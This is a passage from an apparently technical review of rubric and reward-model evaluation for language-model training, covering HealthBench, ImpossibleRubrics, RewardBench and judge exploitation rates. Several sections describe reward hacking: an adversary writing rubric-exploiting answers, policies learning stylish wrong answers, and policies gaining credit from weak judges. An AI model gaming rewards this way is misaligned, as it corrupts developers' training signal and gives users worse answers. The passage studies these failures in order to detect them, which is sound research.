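| Fail every generated criterion | Physicians' rubric loses 55–70% | 42% |

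So making an answer worse by one rubric usually makes it worse by the other, but making it better by one rarely helps with the other. The haemophilia example from the first section shows how this can happen. Response B tells the user to call for help and mentions fluids, but it gives no dose of clotting factor. It might lose points under a generated rubric for not naming the type of haemophilia. Adding the type would fix that but leave the dose missing. But any sensible rubric has a criterion about calling for help, so deleting that advice would lower the score under both. Skalnes and colleagues found some support for this explanation. They rated how similar each generated criterion was to its closest physician-written criterion, on a scale from 0 to 9. Criteria that the original answer passed scored about 4.5, and those it failed scored about 3.5.

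This asymmetry matters for a reward because training pushes a policy toward criteria it doesn't yet meet. A generated rubric can be good at detecting when a model gets worse and still be a poor guide to improving it. The second row of the table also shows that an answer that meets all the physicians' criteria often earns hardly any more reward from a generated rubric, so a policy that improved by the physicians' standard might earn little reward for it.

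The large losses may come partly from the editing method. Edits that fail a whole rubric cut the answers to roughly half their length, and losing that much content will make an answer fail many criteria in any rubric. Edits aimed at a single criterion mostly avoid this problem, leaving 92% of the original length, and the asymmetry persists. Of the generated criteria that an answer initially failed, 82–87% could be made to pass without changing any verdict on the physicians' rubric, while 47–57% of those it initially passed could be made to fail without such a change. But edits meant to fail a criterion still changed about twice as many words as edits meant to pass one (63 against 29). A useful control would be to remove the same amount of text without targeting any criterion.

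The result also depends on which model wrote the answers. The asymmetry appeared for most other models Skalnes and colleagues tried, but not for Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20. GPT-5.6-Terra probably already meets the basic criteria the two rubrics share. A small model that still fails those criteria could improve under both, so the 11% figure may understate what an 8-billion-parameter policy could learn from these rubrics.

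The method could help detect benchmark tuning if a second group of physicians wrote criteria for the same questions. If editing answers to satisfy a revised rubric raised their scores on HealthBench's criteria but not on the second group's, the revision would have captured something particular to HealthBench. Skalnes and colleagues measured transfer only to and from HealthBench's own rubrics, so a high score in their test could reflect good medicine or a resemblance to the benchmark.

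### Medical errors that the rubric does not mention

These edits made answers worse by targeting criteria in a rubric, whereas Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, planted medical errors without consulting the rubric. They had o3 answer questions from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks, then had another model insert one error into each answer and leave the rest unchanged. The errors came from a list of 13 types, such as a wrong dose, a missed drug interaction or advice to wait when the patient needs urgent care.

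Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each. In 80.3% of these reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie between the original answer and the version with the error. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high left the score practically unchanged. Farrow and colleagues summarise the results with a paired AUROC, which is the share of pairs in which the correct or original answer scores higher, plus half the share of ties. A value of 0.5 means the scores don't distinguish between the two answers. HealthBench had the highest value, 0.599, which means the original answer won only about 20 percentage points more often than it lost. Any errors in the original answers were present in both versions.

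Given Farrow and colleagues' result, the losses of 40–70% in the editing experiment suggest only that rubrics are good at detecting faults that somebody has written a criterion for. Physicians writing a rubric can foresee that a model might tell someone with chest pain to wait, but they can't list every wrong number it might give. HealthBench often missed wrong doses and thresholds, even though reviewers largely agreed that these errors matter.

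A HealthBench gain can therefore hide the neglect, described earlier, of material the benchmark doesn't test. Comparing the training rubric with HealthBench won't expose the problem either if both omit the same material.

An earlier experiment in the paper tested whether more specific rubrics catch more errors. Three judges graded 490 pairs of correct and hallucinated (convincing but false) answers from the dataset MedHallu. They used one generic rubric, question-related but fairly general rubrics from OpenRubrics, and highly specific ones from RubricHub. The highly specific rubrics best separated correct answers from hallucinated ones, and the choice of judge mattered less with them.

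However, RubricHub's generator had also received the dataset's "knowledge" field, which contains information about the correct answer. The rubrics therefore differed both in how specific their criteria were and in how much their writer knew. When Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that check facts, the AUROC on the hardest pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662 and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%, so much of the rubrics' performance on these pairs depended on the facts. A fairer test would give the same field to every rubric writer, or to none. Even with this advantage, the specific rubrics failed on many of the hardest pairs.

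Checking claims against web searches caught some of the errors that rubrics missed. In about 78% of 380 HealthBench pairs with tied scores, the search-based checker picked out the planted error as a claim to verify and found it unsupported. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody checked which of those flags were correct.

### Answers written to exploit the rubric

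Planted errors test a rubric against mistakes that were not designed to raise the score, but a policy in training may find answers that do raise it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds an adversary. Its benchmark has 169 tasks in which the supplied documents can't support the conclusion requested, and an honest answer has to say so. Each task comes with a certificate that lists what an answer may and may not claim.

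The model under test writes a rubric from the question and the documents, without seeing the certificate. A second model, the adversary, reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score well. A judge grades that answer and a fixed honest answer, and a verifier checks the adversary's answer against the certificate. The rubric counts as exploited if the adversary's answer breaks the certificate's rules and scores at least as high as the honest one.

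In the paper's main example, the question calls for a single percentage for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents contain no trials on preventing infection, so nobody can derive a probability from them. One of Anthropic's Sonnet models wrote a rubric that gave 20 of its 100 points for answering 0.0%, on the reasoning that no trials meant no chance of working. Another 30 points required one number with no hedging. An answer asserting the unsupported 0.0% scored 100, while the honest answer, that the evidence was missing, scored 36. The rubric in the SQL example failed in the same way, because it too was written as if the request could be met.

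Across 150 tasks, the adversary exploited between 8% (for Opus 5) and 26% (for GPT-5.4-mini) of rubrics. On 45 harder tasks, Qin and colleagues report rates of 36% to 98%. They chose these tasks because at least two of three reference models had already failed on them, so these rates are useful for comparing models but are a poor guide to how often rubrics fail in general.

The rates also depend heavily on the verifier. The researchers kept 45 rubrics written by Opus 5, along with their answers and scores, and changed only the model that checked answers against the certificate. The share of rubrics counted as exploited was 33.3% with Opus 5 as verifier, 66.7% with Gemini-3.8-flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol. The other two verifiers also flagged all 15 cases that Opus 5 flagged, so the disagreement is only about the remaining cases. Nobody has established which verifier is right. Chance in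 the rubric writing also matters. When Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, the adversary exploited some but not all of the rubrics for 27 tasks.

An adversary that reads the rubric is a harsher test than early training, when a policy can find exploits only by chance. Qin and colleagues also ran a small check without an adversary. Sonnet answered 18 of the hard tasks five times each without seeing the rubric. In 13 tasks at least one answer was honest, and in all 13 an honest answer got the generated rubric's top score. This suggests the rubric works for choosing among a few ordinary answers, but with only 13 tasks, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 20%. Training also selects from many more answers over many rounds, and the policy changes in response.

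### Measuring several qualities separately

A rubric can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so some researchers report several qualities side by side. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, audit reusable rubrics, whose criteria apply to many prompts, along four axes:

- Structural adequacy concerns whether each criterion covers one observable behaviour, with a clear scope and no contradictions.
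- Reliability concerns whether scores stay the same across judges, repeated runs and paraphrases of the rubric.
- Preference fit concerns whether the rubric applies to the prompts it is meant for and helps a judge predict which response people prefer.
- Adversarial robustness concerns how often a response can get a high score while violating the purpose of a criterion. The paper calls this share of attempts the verified fool rate.

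None of the six rubric sources compared on four preference datasets came first on every measure. AgentEval's rubrics produced the most agreement between judges, while Auto-Rubric's had the lowest fool rate (30%) and the highest preference accuracy (68.7%). Agreement does not guarantee robustness, because several judges can misread a vague criterion in the same way. If a rubric asks only for a "helpful, factual, and clear" reply, the judges may all approve a fluent message that promises a 60-day return window when the shop's policy allows 30.

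Revising a rubric can improve one quality and worsen another. A team that reports only better agreement between judges may have made its rubric easier to apply consistently without making it harder to exploit.

In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) judge rubrics by a somewhat different set of qualities: agreement with known outcomes, fidelity to the task's requirements, discrimination between solutions, and stability when the same work is regraded. They insist on separating these because a rubric's scores can't show whether it is good. For instance, pass rates may rise after a revision simply because grading has become easier.

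Their method builds a rubric by comparing attempted solutions and looking for differences that no criterion covers. They tested it on 259 spreadsheet tasks, which are easier to check than medical questions because a program can compare each cell with a reference solution. The researchers counted an output as wrong if fewer than 80% of the target cells matched. Their rubrics passed 29.5% of 312 wrong outputs, while rubrics that a model wrote from the task and the original spreadsheet passed 42.6%. Their rubrics also passed all 190 outputs that the benchmark's own checker accepted.

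This comparison has the same weakness as the one with MedHallu. The method's rubric generator received information about how the reference solution changed the original spreadsheet, while the simpler method's rubric writer did not. Revising the rubrics after a single attempted solution did not change the grading, so the advantage seems to come from the initial rubrics, which were written with this extra information and a more detailed prompt. The advantage therefore doesn't show that comparing solutions improves a rubric.

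In a further experiment, Hasanbeig and colleagues revised the rubrics using attempts by three different models. The revised versions contradicted the reference solutions on 10.4% of expected values, compared with 0.2% for the initial versions. AI reviewers examined 19 of these revisions and judged 11 to be improvements, four to be regressions and four neutral. They also found errors in the reference solution for 11 of the 19 tasks. Some of the added disagreement therefore came from correcting the benchmark's mistakes, and some from accepting errors that all three models had made.

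### These tests are benchmarks too

Teams can also tune toward every test in this section. A team can keep whichever rubric does best on RubricBench, or train a rubric generator on the human criteria that come with the benchmark. Accuracy on RubricBench would then rise for the same reasons that a policy's HealthBench score can.

*PReMISE* shows how easily a measurement becomes a goal. After auditing the rubrics, Roy and colleagues repaired them using the audit's own measures as the objective. One procedure drops criteria that don't favour the responses people preferred. It raised preference accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6% on 3,000 pairs not used in the selection, so the gain extends to new pairs from the same datasets. Another procedure rewrites criteria after examining responses that fooled the judge, and accepts a new version only if its fool rate is lower. The fool rate fell from 46.4% to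 36.0%, with almost no loss of agreement between judges. This may be a real gain in robustness, but the fool rate no longer provides independent evidence of it, as a test with a different adversary and verifier would.

*RubricCraft* has a more direct overlap because its rubrics graded the same outputs that had been used to validate the revisions based on three models' attempts. Hasanbeig and colleagues acknowledge this and present the result as evidence for the mechanism rather than as a held-out gain.

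A rubric could do well on ImpossibleRubrics by always rewarding caution, because it would rarely be exploited, so Qin and colleagues added 48 tasks that the documents do answer. Rubrics from three models ranked the correct answer first every time, ahead of an unnecessary refusal and a confident mistake. But a crude rubric that rewards decisive answers also made no errors on these added tasks, although the adversary exploited it on 64% of the hard tasks. The check catches rubrics that reward any refusal, but it could miss a more moderate bias toward caution.

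The rubrics that the researchers wrote from the certificates scored best on the benchmark, with the adversary exploiting them on none of the 45 hard tasks. The verifier used the same certificates to decide what counted as a violation. A rubric generator that had memorised the certificates could therefore match this result without getting better at writing rubrics for new questions.

A direct test of a rubric is most informative when the designers did not use it to choose or revise the rubric, and when the test's authors, judge and responses differ from those of the reported benchmark. Rubricon's correlation with HealthBench's criteria would add little evidence beyond a gain on HealthBench. If Rubricon's rubrics also became better at detecting dosage errors that pharmacists had planted in new answers, the gain would be harder to attribute to HealthBench's wording.

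## Whether a rubric that tests better trains a better model

A direct test of a rubric can back up a benchmark gain only if rubrics that score well on it also tend to train better policies. Most of the evidence on this comes from reward models rather than rubrics, because researchers have trained policies with whole sets of reward models and compared the policies' performance with the reward models' test scores.

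### Choosing an answer and changing the policy

The overoptimisation experiments described earlier used reward models for both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. Best-of-N selection picks the highest-scoring of N responses without changing the policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, which then generates new responses for the reward model to score.

Selection limits the harm a bad score can do, because picking one of 16 responses can make any particular response at most 16 times more common. If one response in a million wrongly gets full marks from the judge, users will see it at most 16 times in a million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Once the policy has sampled that response, training can reinforce it until the policy writes little else.

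Preference accuracy doesn't measure success at either task. It is an average over pairs that somebody else collected, and two artifacts with the same average can have opposite strengths, as in this invented example:

| | A good response against a bad one | Two good responses, one slightly better | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact A | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Artifact B | 80% | 70% | 75% |

Artifact A suits a weak policy that still makes gross mistakes. Once the policy rarely makes them, most comparisons among its responses are like those in the second column, and artifact B gives better guidance. B is also better for best-of-N selection, since several of 40 responses will probably be good and the choice is among those.

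Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the differences between scores. Suppose one artifact scores four responses at 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, and another scores the same four at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Both rank the responses identically, so their accuracy and best-of-N choice are the same. But under the rule given earlier, which multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, the first artifact raises the odds of the best response over the worst by a factor of 1.35 when $\beta = 0.1$, and the second by a factor of about 400. *What makes a reward model a good teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) found that both accuracy and the variance of the scores a policy's responses receive affect training, a finding that *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) also notes.

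GRPO's rescaling removes this particular difference. But if four scores differ by a hundredth because of noise in the judge, the rescaling magnifies that noise just as much as it would a real difference in quality.

### Reward models with known scores

RewardBench, published in 2024, was the first widely used test of reward models. It has 2,985 prompts covering chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse response. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, checked whether RewardBench scores predicted the results of training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with each of nine popular reward models that had high RewardBench scores.

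The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses collected in advance. Before DPO, the model generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model's highest-scoring response was paired with another of random rank, and DPO made the highest-scoring response more likely relative to the other. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons among the nine trained policies and three unmodified models.

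The nine policies scored between 1172 and 1216, which means people would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. The untrained model scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models brought no visible improvement. InternLM2-7B-Reward produced a policy that scored 1204, while the larger InternLM2-20B-Reward produced one that scored 1173. Among these top reward models, RewardBench scores and training results were negatively correlated.

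This result is from 2024 and covers one policy and one training method. It doesn't mean that a reward model with a poor RewardBench score would have trained a better policy. Frick and colleagues picked nine models from the top of the ranking, where the differences in score are small and may be mostly chance, or may reflect how closely each model had been fitted to RewardBench. There is some sign of such fitting. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and its successor agreed less for other developers' reward models than for the ones they had trained themselves. They suggest that the older benchmark may have suffered from "metric capture", which would mean that developers had tuned their reward models to it.

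Frick and colleagues proposed a replacement, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which tests reward models on 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena and on 2,555 prompts with answers that a program can check. Accuracy on the human votes predicted the training results best, with an overall correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model by its weaker categories instead of its average, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

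These correlations are probably too high. Frick and colleagues searched PPE's 12 metrics across 12 domains for the best predictors, using only nine reward models. With nine results, the best of 20 unrelated metrics would typically reach a correlation of about 0.6 by chance. This is the same selection problem that inflates the score of the best of 20 rubrics, though the effect is smaller here because PPE's metrics overlap a good deal. The human votes in PPE also came from the same website as the votes on the trained policies, which may explain part of the correlation.

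Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench* to be a more predictive test by removing a shortcut. Many test pairs set a strong model's answer against a weak model's, so a reward model can succeed by recognising the strong model's style. In RM-Bench, one model usually writes both the correct and the incorrect answer, and each has a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting. The hardest comparisons set a correct answer against a wrong one in a more elaborate style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best average accuracy at 70.1%, got 46.6% of these right.

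RM-Bench scores correlated with training results at 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench (p = 0.51). The policies came from a 13-billion-parameter open model. The comparison used only four reward models. The p-values imply 12 data points, which would fit four reward models measured in three areas (mathematics and reasoning, code, and safety). With so little data, 0.55 and 0.21 are statistically indistinguishable. Liu and colleagues also used a different accuracy measure for code than for the other two areas. They gave a reason, but such choices can make a correlation look stronger than it is.

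Five reward models appear both in RM-Bench's published ranking and in the experiment on Chatbot Arena, which allows a rough cross-check:

| Reward model | RM-Bench accuracy | Arena score of the policy it trained |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 1176 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 69.5% | 1172 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 69.0% | 1200 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 68.3% | 1173 |
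| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 67.1% | 1204 |

The correlation is about −0.6. Five models within three points of one another aren't enough evidence to discredit RM-Bench, just as nine weren't enough to discredit RewardBench. But designers who revise an artifact usually want to interpret differences this small.

### RewardBench 2 and the reward model's origin

Malik and colleagues ran a larger comparison using RewardBench 2, which has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them written by people and not used in earlier benchmarks. On most prompts, a reward model has to find the one correct response among four, so guessing would score 25%. The researchers also had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses to each question from seven other benchmarks. A small open model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote the responses. The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and these best-of-16 results was 0.87.

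They then used 17 of the reward models to train the same Tulu model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that penalises Tulu for moving far from its starting point. The last column shows Tulu's average score on nine benchmarks after training. Its average before training was 54.1.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 selection | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
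| Eight matched to the policy | 55.5–68.5 | 51.2–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| A ninth, also matched | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Three matched, trained on flipped preferences | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two matched in base model but not in training prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The eight matched reward models in the first row differ by up to 13 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them differ by at most 1.2 points. The best policy, at 60.7, came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score of the eight. Across the eight, the correlation between benchmark score and policy score is about −0.2, which is effectively zero. It rises to 0.88 when the ninth model and the three trained on flipped preferences are included. A designer can therefore use the benchmark to detect a reward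 model that is badly wrong, but it helps very little in choosing among several decent ones.

Malik and colleagues call the matched reward models "on-policy", meaning that they started from the same family of models as the policy and learned from prompts like those used in PPO. The term usually describes training data generated by the current policy. The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are "off-policy" in Malik and colleagues' sense. They had the best scores of all 17 both on RewardBench 2 and at best-of-16 selection, but they were among the worst for training, and one of them raised the policy by only 0.4 points. They also had the three highest scores on RM-Bench, so the mismatch isn't limited to one benchmark.

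The paper doesn't establish why the mismatch matters. One possible reason is that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, an effect Malik and colleagues measured separately. A Llama-based reward model might push a Tulu policy toward writing like Llama and make it somewhat less accurate. The question is open for rubrics, since the judge that applies a rubric often comes from a different model family than the policy.

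Two features of the experiment may have made the matched reward models look more alike than they are. First, Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate checkpoint across several training settings, so a reward model that ruins its policy late in training is still scored on the policy's peak. Second, all nine matched models brought the policy close to 60.3, the score of a Tulu model trained on the same preference data with DPO, so the policy and its data may have limited the scores. A harder task or a longer run might separate the reward models more clearly. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own policy instead of downloading the reward model itself.

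### Agreement about prompts and agreement about answers

Selection looks like the easier case because of the 0.87 correlation with best-of-N results, though that correlation depends on the test comparing responses to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that a judge can agree well with reference scores over a whole dataset and still choose badly among responses to the same prompt.

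GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena on a scale from 0 to 100. Across all the responses, its scores correlated with the dataset's reference scores at 0.47. But picking the response with the highest score achieved only 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that always picking the best response would have achieved. GPT-5 identified the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

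Most of the agreement was about which prompts had good answers in general. Let $b_S$ and $b_O$ be the shares of variance in the judge's scores and the reference scores that come from differences between prompts. Then the overall correlation splits into two parts:

$$r = \sqrt{b_S\,b_O}\;r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-b_S)(1-b_O)}\;r_{\text{within}}$$

Landesberg reports shares of 0.74 and 0.81 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, so the within-prompt part makes up only about 0.06 of the total 0.47. The other 0.41 doesn't help choose between two answers to the same question.

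GRPO would discard that 0.41 too, because it subtracts the average reward for each prompt. Landesberg did not train any policies, so the effect on training is an inference. Still, that inference is a reason to distrust a rubric paper that reports only an overall correlation between rubric scores and experts' scores.

Ties made this worse, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave identical ones to two-thirds of the pairs of responses to the same prompt. The judge could often identify the better response even when it had scored both equally. When Landesberg also had it compare the two responses directly on 7,000 pairs, the comparisons recovered 61.2% of the possible improvement, up from 21.1% with separate scores, although 500 of the pairs were easy because they included a deliberately bad response.

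### Less accurate verdicts that trained better policies

Ties matter in rubric training for the same reason. Five equally weighted yes-or-no criteria allow only six rewards, so at least two of any eight responses must tie. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested whether finer verdicts help. They kept the rubrics the same and had the judge either say whether a response met each criterion or rate it from 0 to 10.

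The researchers trained two very small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, using GRPO with eight responses per prompt. The training judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the larger GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-120B then graded the trained models on HealthBench, ResearchQA and held-out questions from the two training datasets. The researchers measured the judges' accuracy by comparing their verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models.

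With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate than yes-or-no verdicts in all four settings. Yet policies trained on ratings scored higher than those trained on verdicts in seven of eight comparisons, and averaged 1.1 points higher across all eight. With the smaller judge, they scored higher in only three of eight. Ratings also reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings examined, and in seven of those they left fewer groups in which every response got the same reward.

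The ratings most likely produced fewer ties because they record partial success, which a yes-or-no verdict does not. For example, a response that mentions a drug's main risk but explains it badly can score higher than one that leaves the risk out. Noise could also reduce ties, but it is a less likely explanation because the ratings were more consistent than yes-or-no verdicts in seven of eight settings when the judge repeated its assessment.

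The study doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant. Zhang and colleagues tried two other changes, and in both the more accurate method also tended to train better policies:

- Asking the judge for its verdict before its explanation gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings and the best policy in 12 of 16.
- Having the judge assess all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, and the resulting policies did better in only six of 16 comparisons. It also produced more ties.

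The same paper shows that selection can produce much larger gains than training. Without any training, letting a judge choose among a policy's responses raised the score by 7.8 points with four responses and by 17.2 points with 40. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 26.4 on the medical questions before training on GPT-OSS-20B's ratings and 28.5 after. On the science questions, it scored 36.5 before and 34.9 after. If these scores are comparable, training brought a small gain in medicine and a small loss in science.

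The contrast isn't entirely fair to training, because the judge in selection appears to have used the test questions' own rubrics, which the final grader also used. A trained policy has to answer without them. A large best-of-N gain under these conditions shows that the judge can apply a rubric, but it is little evidence of whether the policy can learn from it.

A revised rubric may raise a policy's benchmark score but do no better than the old one on a test of preference accuracy. These results make that pattern weaker evidence of tuning toward the benchmark, because the new rubric might instead have raised the score by producing fewer ties, which gives the policy more to learn from. Counting the ties among the policy's own responses takes little work and would help tell the two explanations apart.

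### Predicting the result of training without training

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, try to connect rubric tests to training by proof. Let $\pi$ be the starting policy and $A$ the set of responses that satisfy every criterion in a rubric. Write $\pi_A$ for the policy obtained by sampling from $\pi$ and discarding every response outside $A$. For any policy $q$ that writes only responses in $A$,

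$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_A) + \log\frac{1}{\pi(A)}$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the term before it is zero only when $q = \pi_A$. So if training produces the policy closest to the starting point among those that always satisfy the rubric, it produces exactly $\pi_A$. A designer could then compare two rubrics without training on either. If the starting policy's responses average 62 in quality when they satisfy the first rubric and 66 when they satisfy the second, the second rubric will train the better policy.

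The proof assumes that the starting policy satisfies the whole rubric at least occasionally. If the rubric has ten independent criteria and the policy meets each one half the time, about one response in a thousand meets all ten. The proof also assumes that training continues until the policy satisfies every criterion every time, and that the policy changes no more than it has to.

Training usually stops well before the policy meets every criterion in the rubric, and one of the paper's examples shows why this matters. A user asks for a country's capital, and the rubric has one criterion for the correct answer, Canberra, and two for style. A policy that met all three would answer correctly and stylishly, so the style criteria pose no problem under the theorem. But a plain correct answer gets a third of the reward and a stylish wrong one gets two-thirds, so a policy that can't yet meet all three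 criteria will learn to give stylish wrong answers.

The theorem's idealised training also does not cover reward hacking. If a rare response fools the judge on all criteria, it stays rare in $\pi_A$ relative to the other responses that pass. In an actual run, that response gets full marks while genuine attempts get partial credit, so training makes it common.

In practice, Yang and colleagues don't estimate the averages in the theorem. They test a proposed criterion with two pairs of responses:

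1. A model writes a response that satisfies the current rubric and the new criterion, then edits it as little as possible so that it violates the new criterion.
2. A model writes the best response it can that violates the new criterion, then edits it as little as possible so that it satisfies the criterion.
3. A language model compares the responses in each pair. The criterion enters the rubric only if the version that satisfies it wins both times.

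The second pair detects unnecessary requirements. Suppose a question asks which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion requires at least two separate steps to check the options. If a response has those steps, removing them makes it worse because only the answer is left, so the criterion passes the first comparison. But a response written without that requirement can note that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Adding a second step doesn't improve that response, so the criterion fails the second comparison.

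The researchers tested whether comparing responses works better than reading the rubrics. They added a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from RubricBench, HealthBench and ResearchQA, then asked two language models to identify the better rubric. The models were right 15% to 72% of the time when they read only the rubrics, and below 50% in five of six cases. Their accuracy rose to between 65% and 91% when they used the responses. Comparing responses was clearly better for detecting a planted fault, but detecting such a fault is probably easier than choosing between two sensible rubrics.

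Yang and colleagues also report that their improved rubrics led to better policies. That supports the method as a whole but doesn't validate its predictions. To test them, a team could rank ten rubrics by the response comparison, train several policies with each, and have experts who had no part in the design rank the resulting policies. If the two rankings agreed, the comparison could replace some of the training runs. The language model that compares the responses would still need to be checked against human judgments, because the theorem predicts quality as that model measures it.

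### Crediting the rubric or the method that produced it

*RubricArmor* reports gains in both accuracy and training. Gains in both make tuning toward a single benchmark a less likely explanation, provided that the accuracy test and the benchmark used for the policy come from different sources. They do not show that accuracy caused the better training, because a method can improve both through separate changes, such as correcting criteria and spreading rewards more widely. Removing one change at a time and retraining would show whether the two gains depend on each other.

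Even when training clearly improves, the final rubric may account for little of the improvement. *MetaRubric* tested retraining with its final rubric alone, which recovered 5.0% of the full method's gain in one comparison and 20.7% in another.

The final rubric's criteria could still be good despite these figures. Criteria that suit a policy late in training may be too hard for it at the start. If all its early responses fail them, GRPO gets no training signal, and an easier rubric would have to come first. The benefit would then lie in the sequence of rubrics. The other parts of the method don't necessarily account for the remaining 95% or 79%, since they might also recover little on their own.

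When a rubric changes during training, it is harder to work out what caused a gain, but a retraining test can at least show whether a reader can reuse the final rubric on its own. Someone who adopts the whole method can expect something like the published improvement. Showing that the final rubric is better requires new training runs that start from the original policy and keep that rubric fixed throughout, and a comparison with the old rubric under the same conditions.

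## Testing the trained model with measures the rubric did not shape

Retraining with a fixed rubric can show that a gain is repeatable, but not that the answers are better, because each new policy may learn to score well on the same criteria with the same judge. Several teams have therefore made the replacements described in the layered division of a gain, almost always on small open models.

### Changing only the judge

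Mahmoud and colleagues added two runs on science prompts to the two medical runs described earlier, again with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Within each domain, the two runs differed only in the training judge. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with their panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% in both domains.

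Every 25 training steps, the policy answered 300 test prompts, and the training judge and the panel both graded the answers by the same rubrics. To see what training was teaching, the researchers looked only at criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. Their exploitation rate is

$$E_t = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

where $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N_t$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at checkpoint $t$ but did not at the previous one, and $J_t$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

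| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

The rate can rise even if the policy is not learning exploits faster. Suppose early in training the judge newly credits 50 criteria, 20 of them wrongly, for a rate of 40%. Later, when the policy has mostly stopped improving, the judge newly credits only 30, again 20 of them wrongly. The rate is now 67%, although the number of wrong credits hasn't changed. In these runs, though, the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising while the panel's reward levelled off, so wrong credits must have been accumulating.

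The problem persisted in larger policies. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that an answer merely implied, and accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. A test judge may well make the same kinds of mistakes. If so, changing the judge will reveal only part of the error.

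*Rubric Dropout* makes a similar comparison on prompts from outside the training data. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini, which supplied the training reward, graded the same answers from Qwen3-8B. On HealthBench-Hard, Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. A constant upward bias in GPT-4o-mini's grading can't explain this pattern, because it would raise the whole curve without changing its direction. Sonnet's standards could still have shifted as the answers changed, for example by penalizing an increasingly repetitive style more heavily.

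The paper's remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step. With about half the criteria left out, Sonnet's average score on ResearchQA over steps 400 to 600 was 57.4, compared with 50.4 for ordinary training. The gap was smaller between the best checkpoints, which scored 69.8 with criteria left out and 67.5 with ordinary training. A team that stops training at the right moment would therefore gain 2.3 points rather than 7.0, and with one run per setting, the smaller gain could be chance. Some of the late decline may come from truncation, since every late answer from the ordinary science run reached the length limit.

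### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Three frontier models grading every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of the 300 prompts.
2. Compute how probable the policy finds each of those answers with the rubric in view, as an average log-probability per token, $\ell_{\text{rubric}}$.
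3. Compute the same quantity without the rubric, $\ell_{\text{prompt}}$.
4. Average the difference, $\Delta = \ell_{\text{prompt}} - \ell_{\text{rubric}}$, over all the answers.

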